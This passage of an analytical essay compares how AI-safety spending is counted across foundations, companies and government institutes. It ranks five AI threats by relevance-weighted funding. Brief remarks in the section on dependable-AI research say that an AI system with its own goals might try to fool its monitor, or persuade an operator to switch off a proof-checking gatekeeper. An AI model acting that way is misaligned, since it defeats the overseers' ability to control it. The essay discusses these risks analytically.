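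AI companies have a milder conflict of interest, since they lose little revenue when they close a scammer's chatbot account. The conflict would grow if a large business customer misused a model, or if stricter filters drove away many legitimate users. Wiblin concludes from Meta's record that governments should not rely on voluntary promises from AI companies, and suggests placing expert supervisors inside the companies, as the US Federal Reserve does at large banks. These supervisors could also find out what the misuse teams cost and how much abuse they miss.

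## Programmes that one count includes and another leaves out

SecureBio, a US nonprofit, looks for unknown pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. Coefficient Giving classed its support for this work as biosecurity, which its AI safety figure excludes. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million to speed up this work. The OpenAI Foundation includes biosecurity in its AI Resilience programme, so a tally that counts the whole programme as AI safety would include this grant and leave out Coefficient's.

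### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made the foundation the largest US charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, but Manifund lists the foundation's AI safety giving for 2025 as zero. Both figures can be right, because most of the money seems to have gone to community groups.

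In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the next year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, described it in more detail in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June and wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

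The programme's scope has changed since it began. The last column of the table comes from a 2026 OpenAI Foundation job advert, *Program Officer, AI Resources*.

| Area | Taylor, March | Zaremba, June | Job advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Included | Included | Included |
| AI model safety | Included | Included | Included |
| Children and young people | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyber security | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
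| Jobs and the economy | Separate programme | Separate programme | Included |

A grant to study how AI affects wages would count as AI resilience according to the advert but not according to Zaremba's division of the programmes. However, Zaremba calls economic effects part of the "broader AI resilience agenda", so he does not exclude them entirely.

Nobody outside the OpenAI Foundation can say how much each area receives. By December the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. Those sums cover everything it funds, including medical research. In August the foundation reported good progress towards the $1 billion but gave no breakdown by programme. In November, none of the ten latest posts on its news page listed the resilience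 grants that Zaremba had promised to publish.

Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 started from the $130 million in resilience grants and the $1 billion plan. It apparently makes no deduction for biosecurity or for research on children. Suppose the $250 million is split equally among Zaremba's four areas, at $62.5 million each. Coefficient had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity in 2026 by September. The result depends on how a tally treats that money:

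| Treatment of biosecurity grants | OpenAI Foundation | Coefficient's biosecurity grants | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted only inside AI Resilience | $250M | $0 | $250M |
| Counted at both foundations | $250M | $150M | $400M |
| Counted at neither | $187.5M | $0 | $187.5M |

Manifund's list is now based roughly on the rule in the first row. Its grand total for 2026 would rise by about 8 percent if biosecurity counted at both foundations and fall by about 3 percent if it counted at neither. The inconsistency has a much larger effect on estimates for a single threat. Someone using the first rule to estimate philanthropic spending on AI-enabled biological attacks would find $62.5 million from the OpenAI Foundation and nothing from Coefficient, which committed 2.4 times as much.

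The two foundations paid for the same kind of work at SecureBio, so what they funded does not justify the difference in counting. SecureBio credits Coefficient and others with helping it to expand wastewater sequencing, start on nasal swabs and build software that recognises engineered sequences. Coefficient's old grants list, under its former name Open Philanthropy, shows $570,000 for SecureBio's early-warning project. The new grant should cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three and extend the swab programme to three more cities. SecureBio expects most of the gain in speed to come from transport, automation and data handling rather than new research. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because sequencing supplies cost so much. More money would clearly buy more of the same protection here, unlike in the search for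 software flaws.

SecureBio also evaluates the biological risks of AI models, which most people would call AI safety work, and OpenAI has paid for some of those evaluations. The new grant may fund only the detection team. A tally that put all of a recipient's grants in one category would therefore misclassify either SecureBio's detection work or its model evaluations.

### Similar work paid for by the company

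Manifund's list includes OpenAI's foundation but not the company, which spends money on the same problems. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September 2026, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access to its security models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. This is four times Manifund's estimate for the foundation, though the comparison overstates the company's spending because much of the billion is access to its own products. Still, the support should reach much the same people as the foundation's cyber grants, which Zaremba intends for organisations too poor to modernise their defences quickly.

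OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a start-up that works on defences against AI-enabled biological weapons, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). A list of grants would leave out this investment even if the start-up did the same work as a nonprofit. OpenAI has also offered $5 million for research on how generative AI affects teenagers. It filed the announcement, *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), under "Safety", so a count based on funders' labels would include the money, although the research addresses none of the five threats.

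Some of the foundation's future giving may not be in cash. Its new AI Resources team is looking for ways to give grantees computing power and access to models, some of it from OpenAI, and wants to learn whether this helps more than money would. Someone counting this spending could record a year of free model access at its list price, record it at what it cost to provide, or leave it out.

Labels also affect effective spending, because the relevance weight, w, applies only to outside money. If a funder relabels an outside grant of size G as AI safety, effective spending rises by

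(1 − w) × G

If unlabelled grants have a weight of 0.3 and labelled grants count in full, relabelling Coefficient's $150 million of biosecurity grants as AI safety would add $105 million to effective spending against biological attacks without funding any extra tests. The only way to avoid this is to give labelled grants relevance weights too, so that wastewater sequencing has the same weight whoever pays for it.

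### Two government institutes with new names

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 from a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The initial sum was about $130 million (at about $1.30 to the pound), more than a fifth of what Manifund lists for all philanthropists in 2025. A count of spending by government bodies with "AI safety" in their names would have shown a large fall when the institute changed its name.

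The institute's work changed much less. Before the renaming, it tested whether models could help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users could get around their safeguards. It still runs such tests, including on simulated company networks. It also supports more research on loss of control than it did before. Business Today (2026) reports that the institute created The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The fund opened in July 2025, five months after the institute dropped "safety" from its name.

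OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money is for research on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI". Few people would dispute that this is AI safety, but Manifund's list omits the money because it has no row for the British government or for OpenAI the company. The list does have a figure for the OpenAI Foundation, which probably includes studies of children's use of chatbots.

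Some of the institute's priorities changed when it was renamed. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud. A count by activity would show somewhat more effort against AI-enabled fraud and no sudden drop in other work.

The US AI Safety Institute was much smaller, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a search for "safety" or "security" would miss it. The department asked it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess the AI systems of rival countries. An analyst would need to judge those assessments separately. Testing whether a Chinese model would help someone make a pathogen protects against a biological attack, but measuring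 whether it is better than American models at mathematics does not protect against any of the five threats.

The names and total budgets of both institutes are poor guides to what they spend on each kind of work. An institute could move half its staff from alignment to cyber security, halving its spending on loss of control, without changing its total budget. Detecting that shift would require figures for the number of staff or the amount of computing used on each kind of work.

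### Public research on dependable AI

Governments also fund research on reliable AI systems, often without calling it AI safety. This is the main spending not counted as AI safety that might reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Cyber defence and biosecurity mostly address attacks by people, and competition enforcement could increase the risk of losing control.

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million over two years. It funds research on machine-learning systems that engineers can show with high confidence to be safe. Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost, so a tally that adds academic funding to foundation grants may count that part twice.

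Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to put a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and the machinery it controls, such as a power grid. Researchers, with help from AI, first build a mathematical model of the grid and write down what must never happen to it. The AI system must then supply a proof that its plan keeps the risk below an agreed limit. A simpler program checks the proof and blocks any plan that fails.

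Defence research has mostly dealt with narrower systems. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, for example, worked on vehicles and aircraft that use machine learning. One approach is to monitor the learned part while it runs and switch to a simple, well-understood controller when conditions differ too much from those in testing.

This kind of monitoring is probably the most applicable to advanced AI, because it doesn't assume that the learned part can be trusted. Redwood Research's work on control starts from a similar premise. But an AI system with goals of its own might try to fool its monitor, which a drone's vision system does not do. It is also hard to imagine a simple fallback controller for an AI agent that writes software or runs a company's research.

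Mathematical proof can be applied where people can state exactly what they want to prevent. An engineer can specify that an aircraft must stay on the runway while taxiing, but nobody has a comparable specification for a general assistant that advises millions of people. A proof also covers only what is in the mathematical model, so a gatekeeper for a power grid would not stop an AI system from persuading an operator to switch the gatekeeper off. Safeguarded AI deserves a high weight for its aim, but it may only protect well-understood machinery.

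Research on robustness probably carries over least to preventing loss of control. Making a car recognise a stop sign in fog reduces accidents, but loss of control involves a capable system that pursues the wrong goal, perhaps very reliably. Robustness research would help if small changes to a model's input could also switch off its good behaviour. A funder would have to read about individual projects to know which kind of robustness research it was paying for.

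The two programmes with published sums are small. If Safeguarded AI spends its £59 million evenly over four years, it costs about $19 million a year. The National Science Foundation's programme cost about $10 million a year. Counted in full, the two would equal about 5 percent of Manifund's total for 2025. With the 0.2 weight Leech used for adjacent academic work, they would add about $6 million. A defence budget of $100 million a year, weighted at 0.05, would add another $5 million. Even if these guesses are several times too low, the outside research adds less than the $160 million that Coefficient gave to Resolution alone.

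### Counting by activity and threat

A better tally would classify each item by what the money pays for and which threat the work addresses. It would record the funder's own label in a separate column, where it can't affect the total. It would also show who pays, over how many years, and whether the sum is cash, an investment or access to a product. The items above would then look like this:

| Item | Published sum | Activity | Threat | Reason it is borderline |
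|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's detection grant | $17.2M | Finding unknown pathogens | Biological attack | Also detects natural outbreaks |
| Investment in Red Queen Bio | Part of $15M | Developing defences | Biological attack | Investors may get the money back |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1B | Security tools and training | Cyberattack | Partly access to OpenAI's own products |
| OpenAI's gift to The Alignment Project | $7.5M | Alignment research | Loss of control | A government fund could report it again |
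| Safeguarded AI | £59M | Proofs and gatekeepers | Loss of control | May work only for well-understood machinery |
| OpenAI's research on teenagers | $5M | Studying effects of AI use | None of the five | OpenAI files it under "Safety" |

Sorting grants by purpose takes more work than copying totals from foundations' websites. Even the researchers who tracked US biodefence money item by item left most of it in a multipurpose category. When a grant serves several purposes, someone has to choose a share or a weight, and reasonable people will choose differently. Publishing the borderline items lets readers change those choices. A reader who thinks SecureBio's work is mainly for natural outbreaks can lower the weight on its $17.2 million, but must then do the same for Coefficient's grants to the same project.

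A funder's purpose is still useful to an analyst because it can change the work. SecureBio looks for engineered sequences and plans to pay consultants to find gaps that an attacker could use. A health agency that wants to track flu has little reason to do either. But both are activities, so they should raise the project's weight whether the money comes from an AI programme or a biosecurity one.

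## How the ranking of underfunded threats changes

There is no published breakdown by threat of spending labelled as AI safety, so any comparison of the five threats has to start with guesses. One reasonable set of guesses divides up the $566 million listed for 2025 in Manifund's November 2026 list. It assigns $400 million to loss of control, because the largest known grants pay for alignment and control research. It assigns $50 million each to cyberattacks and biological attacks, and $10 million each to concentration of power and fraud. The remaining $46 million is for training and other general work.

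Two of these guesses have some support. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar reports knowing of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on AI-driven concentration of power, some of them part-time. Forty people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million. For biological attacks, *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a 2024 estimate made for Open Philanthropy in about 40 hours, puts grants explicitly about AI and biology at $1 million to $10 million a year. Its author expected most such work to be counted as AI safety instead. Biosecurity giving has grown since, so $50 million is possible but may be too high.

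### The five threats side by side

| Threat | Labelled money (assumed) | Outside budget | Payer's purpose | Part closest to the AI threat | Effect on the threat | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | $50M | $12.5B, US civilian agencies, 2026 | Protecting government networks and services | About 40%, in departments that also protect outsiders | Reduces it | Slightly down, with less help for outsiders |
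| AI-enabled biological attack | $50M | $6.7B, four US health agencies, 2025 | Preparing for outbreaks and listed threats | $590M of research not tied to one pathogen | Reduces it | Large cuts proposed, mostly refused so far |
| Concentration of power | $10M | $360M, US civil competition work, 2027 request | Keeping markets competitive | About $36M | Probably reduces it a little | Flat, with fewer staff |
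| AI-enabled fraud and manipulation | $10M | $7B, Meta and TikTok | Keeping users and advertisers | Not published | Reduces it, though scam ads earn money | Unclear, with more automation |
| Loss of control | $400M | About $130M, US and British research | Making machines dependable | About $29M | Probably reduces it | Unknown |

The outside budgets are annual and mostly American. The platforms' figures are worldwide because neither company reports them by country, and Meta's is from 2023. The $130 million for loss of control includes about $29 million a year for two research programmes combined, and the rest is a guess of $100 million for defence research. The cyber figure excludes the Defense Department, whose security spending might be just as large.

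Confusing multi-year totals with annual budgets is an easy way to get such a table badly wrong. The biosecurity estimate initially put the US share of government spending at about 90 percent because it counted a five-year request of $88.2 billion as one year's budget. A reader spotted the error and put the share at about 25 percent.

### Break-even weights

The break-even weight is labelled money divided by the outside budget.

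| Threat and outside budget | Calculation | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, platforms' safety budgets | $10M ÷ $7B | 0.14% |
| Cyberattack, civilian agencies | $50M ÷ $12.5B | 0.4% |
| Biological attack, all countermeasures | $50M ÷ $6.7B | 0.75% |
| Biological attack, research not tied to one pathogen | $50M ÷ $590M | 8.5% |
| Concentration of power, all civil competition work | $10M ÷ $360M | 2.8% |
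| Concentration of power, AI-related cases | $10M ÷ $36M | 28% |
| Loss of control, research on dependable AI | $400M ÷ $130M | over 300% |

For fraud, the outside money almost certainly does more than the labelled money. The platforms would pass the break-even point if they had 50 people working on AI-enabled scams, at $200,000 each, and that work was as useful as labelled work. The cyber threshold also looks easy to reach. The White House has proposed cutting about $61 million from CISA's regional operations and break-in tests. If a dollar spent on those services did as much as a labelled dollar, they alone would exceed the labelled $50 million.

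Loss of control is the opposite case. Even if each outside dollar counted as much as a labelled dollar, the outside research would raise effective spending by only a third. For it to contribute more than the labelled research, each outside dollar would have to do more good than three labelled dollars, which is implausible for research on aircraft and driverless cars.

Concentration of power falls in between. Its threshold is low, at 2.8 percent, if all the cases help, but it rises to 28 percent if only the AI-related ones do. A case about access to search data may not reach the higher threshold.

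All of these thresholds are rising. Manifund expects labelled giving to more than triple in 2026. If each threat kept its share of that giving and the outside budgets stayed the same, the break-even weight would rise to about 1.3 percent for cyberattacks and 2.4 percent for biological attacks.

### Published recounts

Nobody seems to have published a recount for all five threats. The closest is a chart in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, which shows about $10 billion a year for catastrophic pandemics and $1 billion for AI alignment and control. Both estimates are deliberately high.

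According to a note on the pandemic figure, the world spent around $130 billion on preventing and limiting outbreaks in 2024, but most of that would not help against a new engineered pandemic. Some of it pays for vaccines against known diseases, for example, and some for protection against anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, weighted the spending by relevance and arrived at $1 billion to $10 billion, or about 0.8 to 8 percent of the total. 80,000 Hours also thinks that under $100 million, less than 0.1 percent of the total, goes to the work that seems most effective against the worst cases.

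Lewis had made a similar estimate earlier, in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, written early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He guessed that existing spending was worth about $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality. He put US biosecurity spending at around $3 billion for 2019, while 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* gives $17 billion for US biodefence in the same year. The figures differ more than fivefold because they cover different programmes.

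A relevance weight therefore makes sense only for a particular budget. A billion dollars of useful work is a third of $3 billion but less than 1 percent of $130 billion. The $6.7 billion for countermeasures covers much less than the world total and excludes general outbreak control, so its weight should probably be near the top of Lewis's range or above it. But Lewis was judging relevance to any catastrophic pandemic, and only some of those would involve AI, which is a reason to lower the weight.

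The 80,000 Hours chart includes discounted outside spending in its pandemic figure but not in its AI figure, which is an estimate for alignment and control work. The comparison is still fair for loss of control, because adding outside research would hardly change the AI figure. It would be misleading for AI-enabled cyberattacks, because most of the relevant spending is not counted as AI safety.

Comparisons like this also go out of date quickly. In his profile, Lewis compared his $1 billion figure with tens of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. By November 2026, Manifund expected AI safety giving to total $1.85 billion that year, more than the lower end of Lewis's newer range for pandemics.

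### The ranking at low, middle and high weights

Weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent roughly cover the range of these published judgements. The table shows effective spending, in millions of dollars, for every outside budget at each weight.

| Threat | Labelled only | Low (0.1%) | Middle (1%) | High (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 10 | 10 | 14 | 46 |
| Fraud and manipulation | 10 | 17 | 80 | 710 |
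| Biological attack | 50 | 57 | 117 | 720 |
| Cyberattack | 50 | 63 | 175 | 1,300 |
| Loss of control | 400 | 400 | 401 | 413 |

Loss of control changes rank the most, from having by far the most money at the low and middle weights to having the second least at the high weight. Cyberattacks overtake it in funding at a weight of 2.8 percent, biological attacks at 5.3 percent and fraud at 5.7 percent. All three weights are within the range that Lewis's estimates imply, so a careful analyst could defend either order.

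Fraud's position changes almost as much. When only labelled money is counted, fraud ties with concentration of power for last place. At the high weight, it has fifteen times as much money and is nearly level with biological attacks, which it would overtake at a weight of about 13 percent. Cyberattacks stay ahead of both at every weight.

Counting company spending could cancel the biggest change in the ranking, in which cyberattacks overtake loss of control as the best-funded threat. Anthropic's safety work, which might cost $1.2 billion a year in compute, also counts as labelled spending. If all of it went to preventing loss of control, that threat would have about $1.6 billion and would remain the best funded even at the high weight. Cyberattacks would overtake it only at a weight of 12.5 percent. Some of the compute surely goes to preventing misuse, so the threshold is probably between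 2.8 and 12.5 percent, before adding other laboratories' spending.

Concentration of power has the least funding whenever all budgets are counted at the same percentage. But some budgets are more relevant than others, so they should not all have the same weight, and different weights can change the ranking. If antitrust counted at 5 percent and the platforms' budgets at 0.2 percent, concentration of power would have more funding than fraud, $28 million compared with $24 million.

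The estimate of outside spending on concentration of power may also be far too low. As Hadshar points out, many people in governments, the legal system, universities and civil society work to keep power in check, though very few of them think about AI. If they spend $10 billion a year on this, counting 1 percent of it would add $100 million, which would put concentration of power ahead of fraud and almost level with biological attacks. It is hard to say whether courts and election monitors would be any use against a group with a large AI workforce. Hadshar worries that an AI-enabled takeover could bypass these institutions.

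Money labelled for one threat can also help with another. Hadshar lists alignment audits and better security inside AI companies as promising ways to stop someone from secretly training a model to serve them. If 5 percent of the $400 million labelled for loss of control paid for these measures, adding that $20 million to the $10 million labelled for concentration of power would triple it. At the low weight, work on fraud would then have the least funding.

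### A negative weight for antitrust

Competition enforcement could have a negative weight against loss of control because it may shorten the leading developer's lead. A weight of minus 10 percent would subtract $36 million from $401 million. Cyberattacks would then overtake loss of control at 2.5 percent instead of 2.8, and nothing else in the ranking would change. A weight of about minus 56 percent would halve the labelled $400 million.

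A small negative weight changes the result far more where labelled spending is small. If an administration used merger approvals to get favours from AI companies, some enforcement could make concentration of power worse. With a weight of minus 2.8 percent, the $360 million would cancel the $10 million of labelled money. Effective spending would then be zero, and the formula would give the next dollar infinite value.

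That answer is absurd because harmful spending makes the problem bigger but does not restore the easy opportunities that earlier donors have used up. An analyst should therefore raise the threat's importance instead of reducing its effective spending. The same correction would apply to loss of control, though the amounts there are too small for the choice to matter.

### Why little money does not mean underfunding

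The value of the next dollar also depends on importance and tractability, and differences in importance can be much larger than any in the spending table. 80,000 Hours gives 14 points for importance to removing a 1 percent risk of extinction and 8 to adding $100 billion a year to world output. Ending the estimated $158 billion that Americans lose to fraud each year would score about 8 if it added that much to output. This score is generous because fraud mostly moves money from victims to criminals, and much of it involves no AI.

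The six-point gap is a thousandfold difference, while the largest gap in effective spending in the table is fortyfold, or 3.2 points. A donor who accepts these scores and thinks loss of control carries even a 1 percent risk of extinction would rank it far above fraud, whichever weights are right. A donor who doubts the extinction risk, or thinks nothing can reduce it, could rank fraud higher.

Spending affects the ranking more when threats are similarly important. At the middle weight, loss of control has about 30 times as much effective spending as concentration of power. For the next dollar to do equal good on both, the combined importance and tractability of loss of control would have to be 30 times as great. By 80,000 Hours' standard, a thirtyfold difference is close to a tie. Including Anthropic's compute would raise the spending ratio to nearly 120, enough to favour concentration of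 power with reasonable confidence if the two threats were equally important and tractable.

There is serious doubt about how tractable AI-driven concentration of power is. Hadshar thinks it is too early to know what would reduce it, and warns that badly executed plans could backfire. The profile ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. A sudden $100 million might therefore do less good than one would expect from the small budget, at least until somebody has tested a few approaches.

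The threat that receives the most money can also be badly underfunded. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what a society should pay if its members care only about their own survival and consumption. Governments commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP was worthwhile.

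*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* extends Jones's model to people who also care somewhat about strangers, and uses foreign aid budgets to estimate how much they care. This raises a rough lower bound on spending from 1.8 to 4 percent of GDP. The essay estimates that the US currently spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on AI safety, and says that even the selfish version of the model implies spending closer to $100 billion at a minimum.

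Outside money would not close that gap. The outside budgets in the comparison total about $27 billion, little more than a quarter of $100 billion, and that counts every dollar in full, including the money for flu vaccines and road-paving inspectors' passwords.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In its baseline case, AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, but society should still refuse to develop it if the one-off risk of extinction were above 0.28 percent. The paper calls present underinvestment in safety "colossal".

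These models are stronger evidence that total spending is too low than that any particular threat needs more money. They treat existential risk from AI as a single problem, and none of the results above shows how to divide the ideal budget between threats such as a rogue system and an engineered virus. The results also depend on how much spending can reduce the risk. If extra safety research achieved nothing, the right amount to spend on it would be zero, however great the danger.

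### Gaps inside large budgets

Linda Linsefors argues in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* that donors should ask how much money goes to a solution, not to the whole problem. Her clearest example is nuclear war. Governments and charities spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing it, but only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people afterwards, such as foods that grow without sunlight.

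The biosecurity figures fit her argument. Philanthropists give about $1 billion a year to biosecurity, but according to *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, only around 4 percent goes to priorities for the most catastrophic pandemics. The paper found hardly any philanthropic money outside the effective altruism movement for advanced protective equipment or for ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air. Grants for screening DNA orders probably totaled between $1 million and $10 million a year.

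A fair comparison between screening and the whole biological threat has to scale down importance as well as spending. If screening gets $5 million and the whole threat has effective spending of $117 million, screening looks 23 times as neglected. If perfect screening would remove a tenth of the threat, it is also only a tenth as important, so its advantage falls to a little over twofold. Counting the screening that DNA suppliers probably pay for themselves would reduce the advantage further.

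Some solutions also deserve to be neglected, and a donor who looks at a field too narrowly can easily mistake a crowded one for an empty one. A biotechnology worker gave Linsefors the example of a company that has almost no competitors making its kind of sensor, but many selling other tests for the same purpose. Another reader disputed her claim that only a few organisations protect rainforests, and said that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions.

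Her objection is still the strongest argument against using the effective-spending table to choose grants. At the high weight, fraud has $710 million, but that money does not pay for campaigns to make platforms verify advertisers. Cyber defence has even more, but the volunteers who patch open-source software are short of time. The table is more useful for someone choosing a field to work in for ten years, because the best solution within a field will probably change in that time.

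### Outside money can disappear

Agencies and companies can cut outside spending for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress may want to save money, or a platform may decide to remove fewer posts. *Global catastrophic biological risks* quotes Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, on "COVID fatigue" in government. Lewis says health security usually goes through a cycle of panic and neglect, with a burst of money after each disaster and little once memories fade.

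This uncertainty makes labelled money more valuable than a calculation from the average budget would show. At the middle weight, cyberattacks have $175 million of effective spending, of which $125 million is outside money. If the outside money vanished, $50 million would remain, and the next labelled dollar would be worth 3.5 times as much as it is now. With a 20 percent chance of this, the expected value of a labelled dollar would be 1.5 times its present value. Using the average budget of $150 million instead would give 1.17 times.

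Outside budgets seldom vanish completely, so the real adjustment should be smaller. A donor with reserves could wait and step in after a cut, although trained staff may have left by then. It is probably best to consider how each budget is expected to change as well as this year's amount, as 80,000 Hours also suggests.

Funding labelled as AI safety is also vulnerable. Coefficient Giving supplied most of Manifund's total for 2025, so a change of priorities at that one foundation could reduce this funding more than most acts of Congress could. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX already wiped out millions of dollars of philanthropic funding for catastrophic risks. A similar shock would be worse for work on loss of control than a federal budget cut, because that work has little funding outside that label.

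### Donors may withdraw

Publishing a recount could reduce spending. A foundation that reads that cyber defence already has $1.3 billion of effective spending might move its money elsewhere. No published study seems to have measured how often this happens with AI threats, but the possible error is easy to calculate.

Suppose donors believe the outside weight for cyber defence is 10 percent and withdraw all $50 million of labelled money, expecting effective spending to fall by 4 percent. If the true weight is 0.1 percent, effective spending falls by 80 percent, from about $63 million to $12.5 million. Withdrawing the labelled money for loss of control would be a disaster at any plausible weight.

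Donors could also make the opposite mistake and ignore outside money. If the weight is 10 percent, they could keep giving to a threat where their $50 million adds little, while concentration of power gets almost nothing. But a donor can correct that mistake by moving next year's grants, which takes less time than rebuilding a research group that has closed. When the weight is this uncertain, a foundation should shift new money gradually before it cuts existing grants.

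Instead of leaving, it could also try to influence how the existing money is spent. Lewis distinguishes between adding to the general biosecurity budget, steering that budget towards the worst risks, and funding separate work. He favours steering because so much money and expertise are already there. If a campaign raised the average relevance of the $6.7 billion for countermeasures from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, it would add $6.7 million of effective spending a year. At a cost of $2 million, the campaign would be good value even if its effect lasted only one year. Such work can achieve more when the outside budget is larger.
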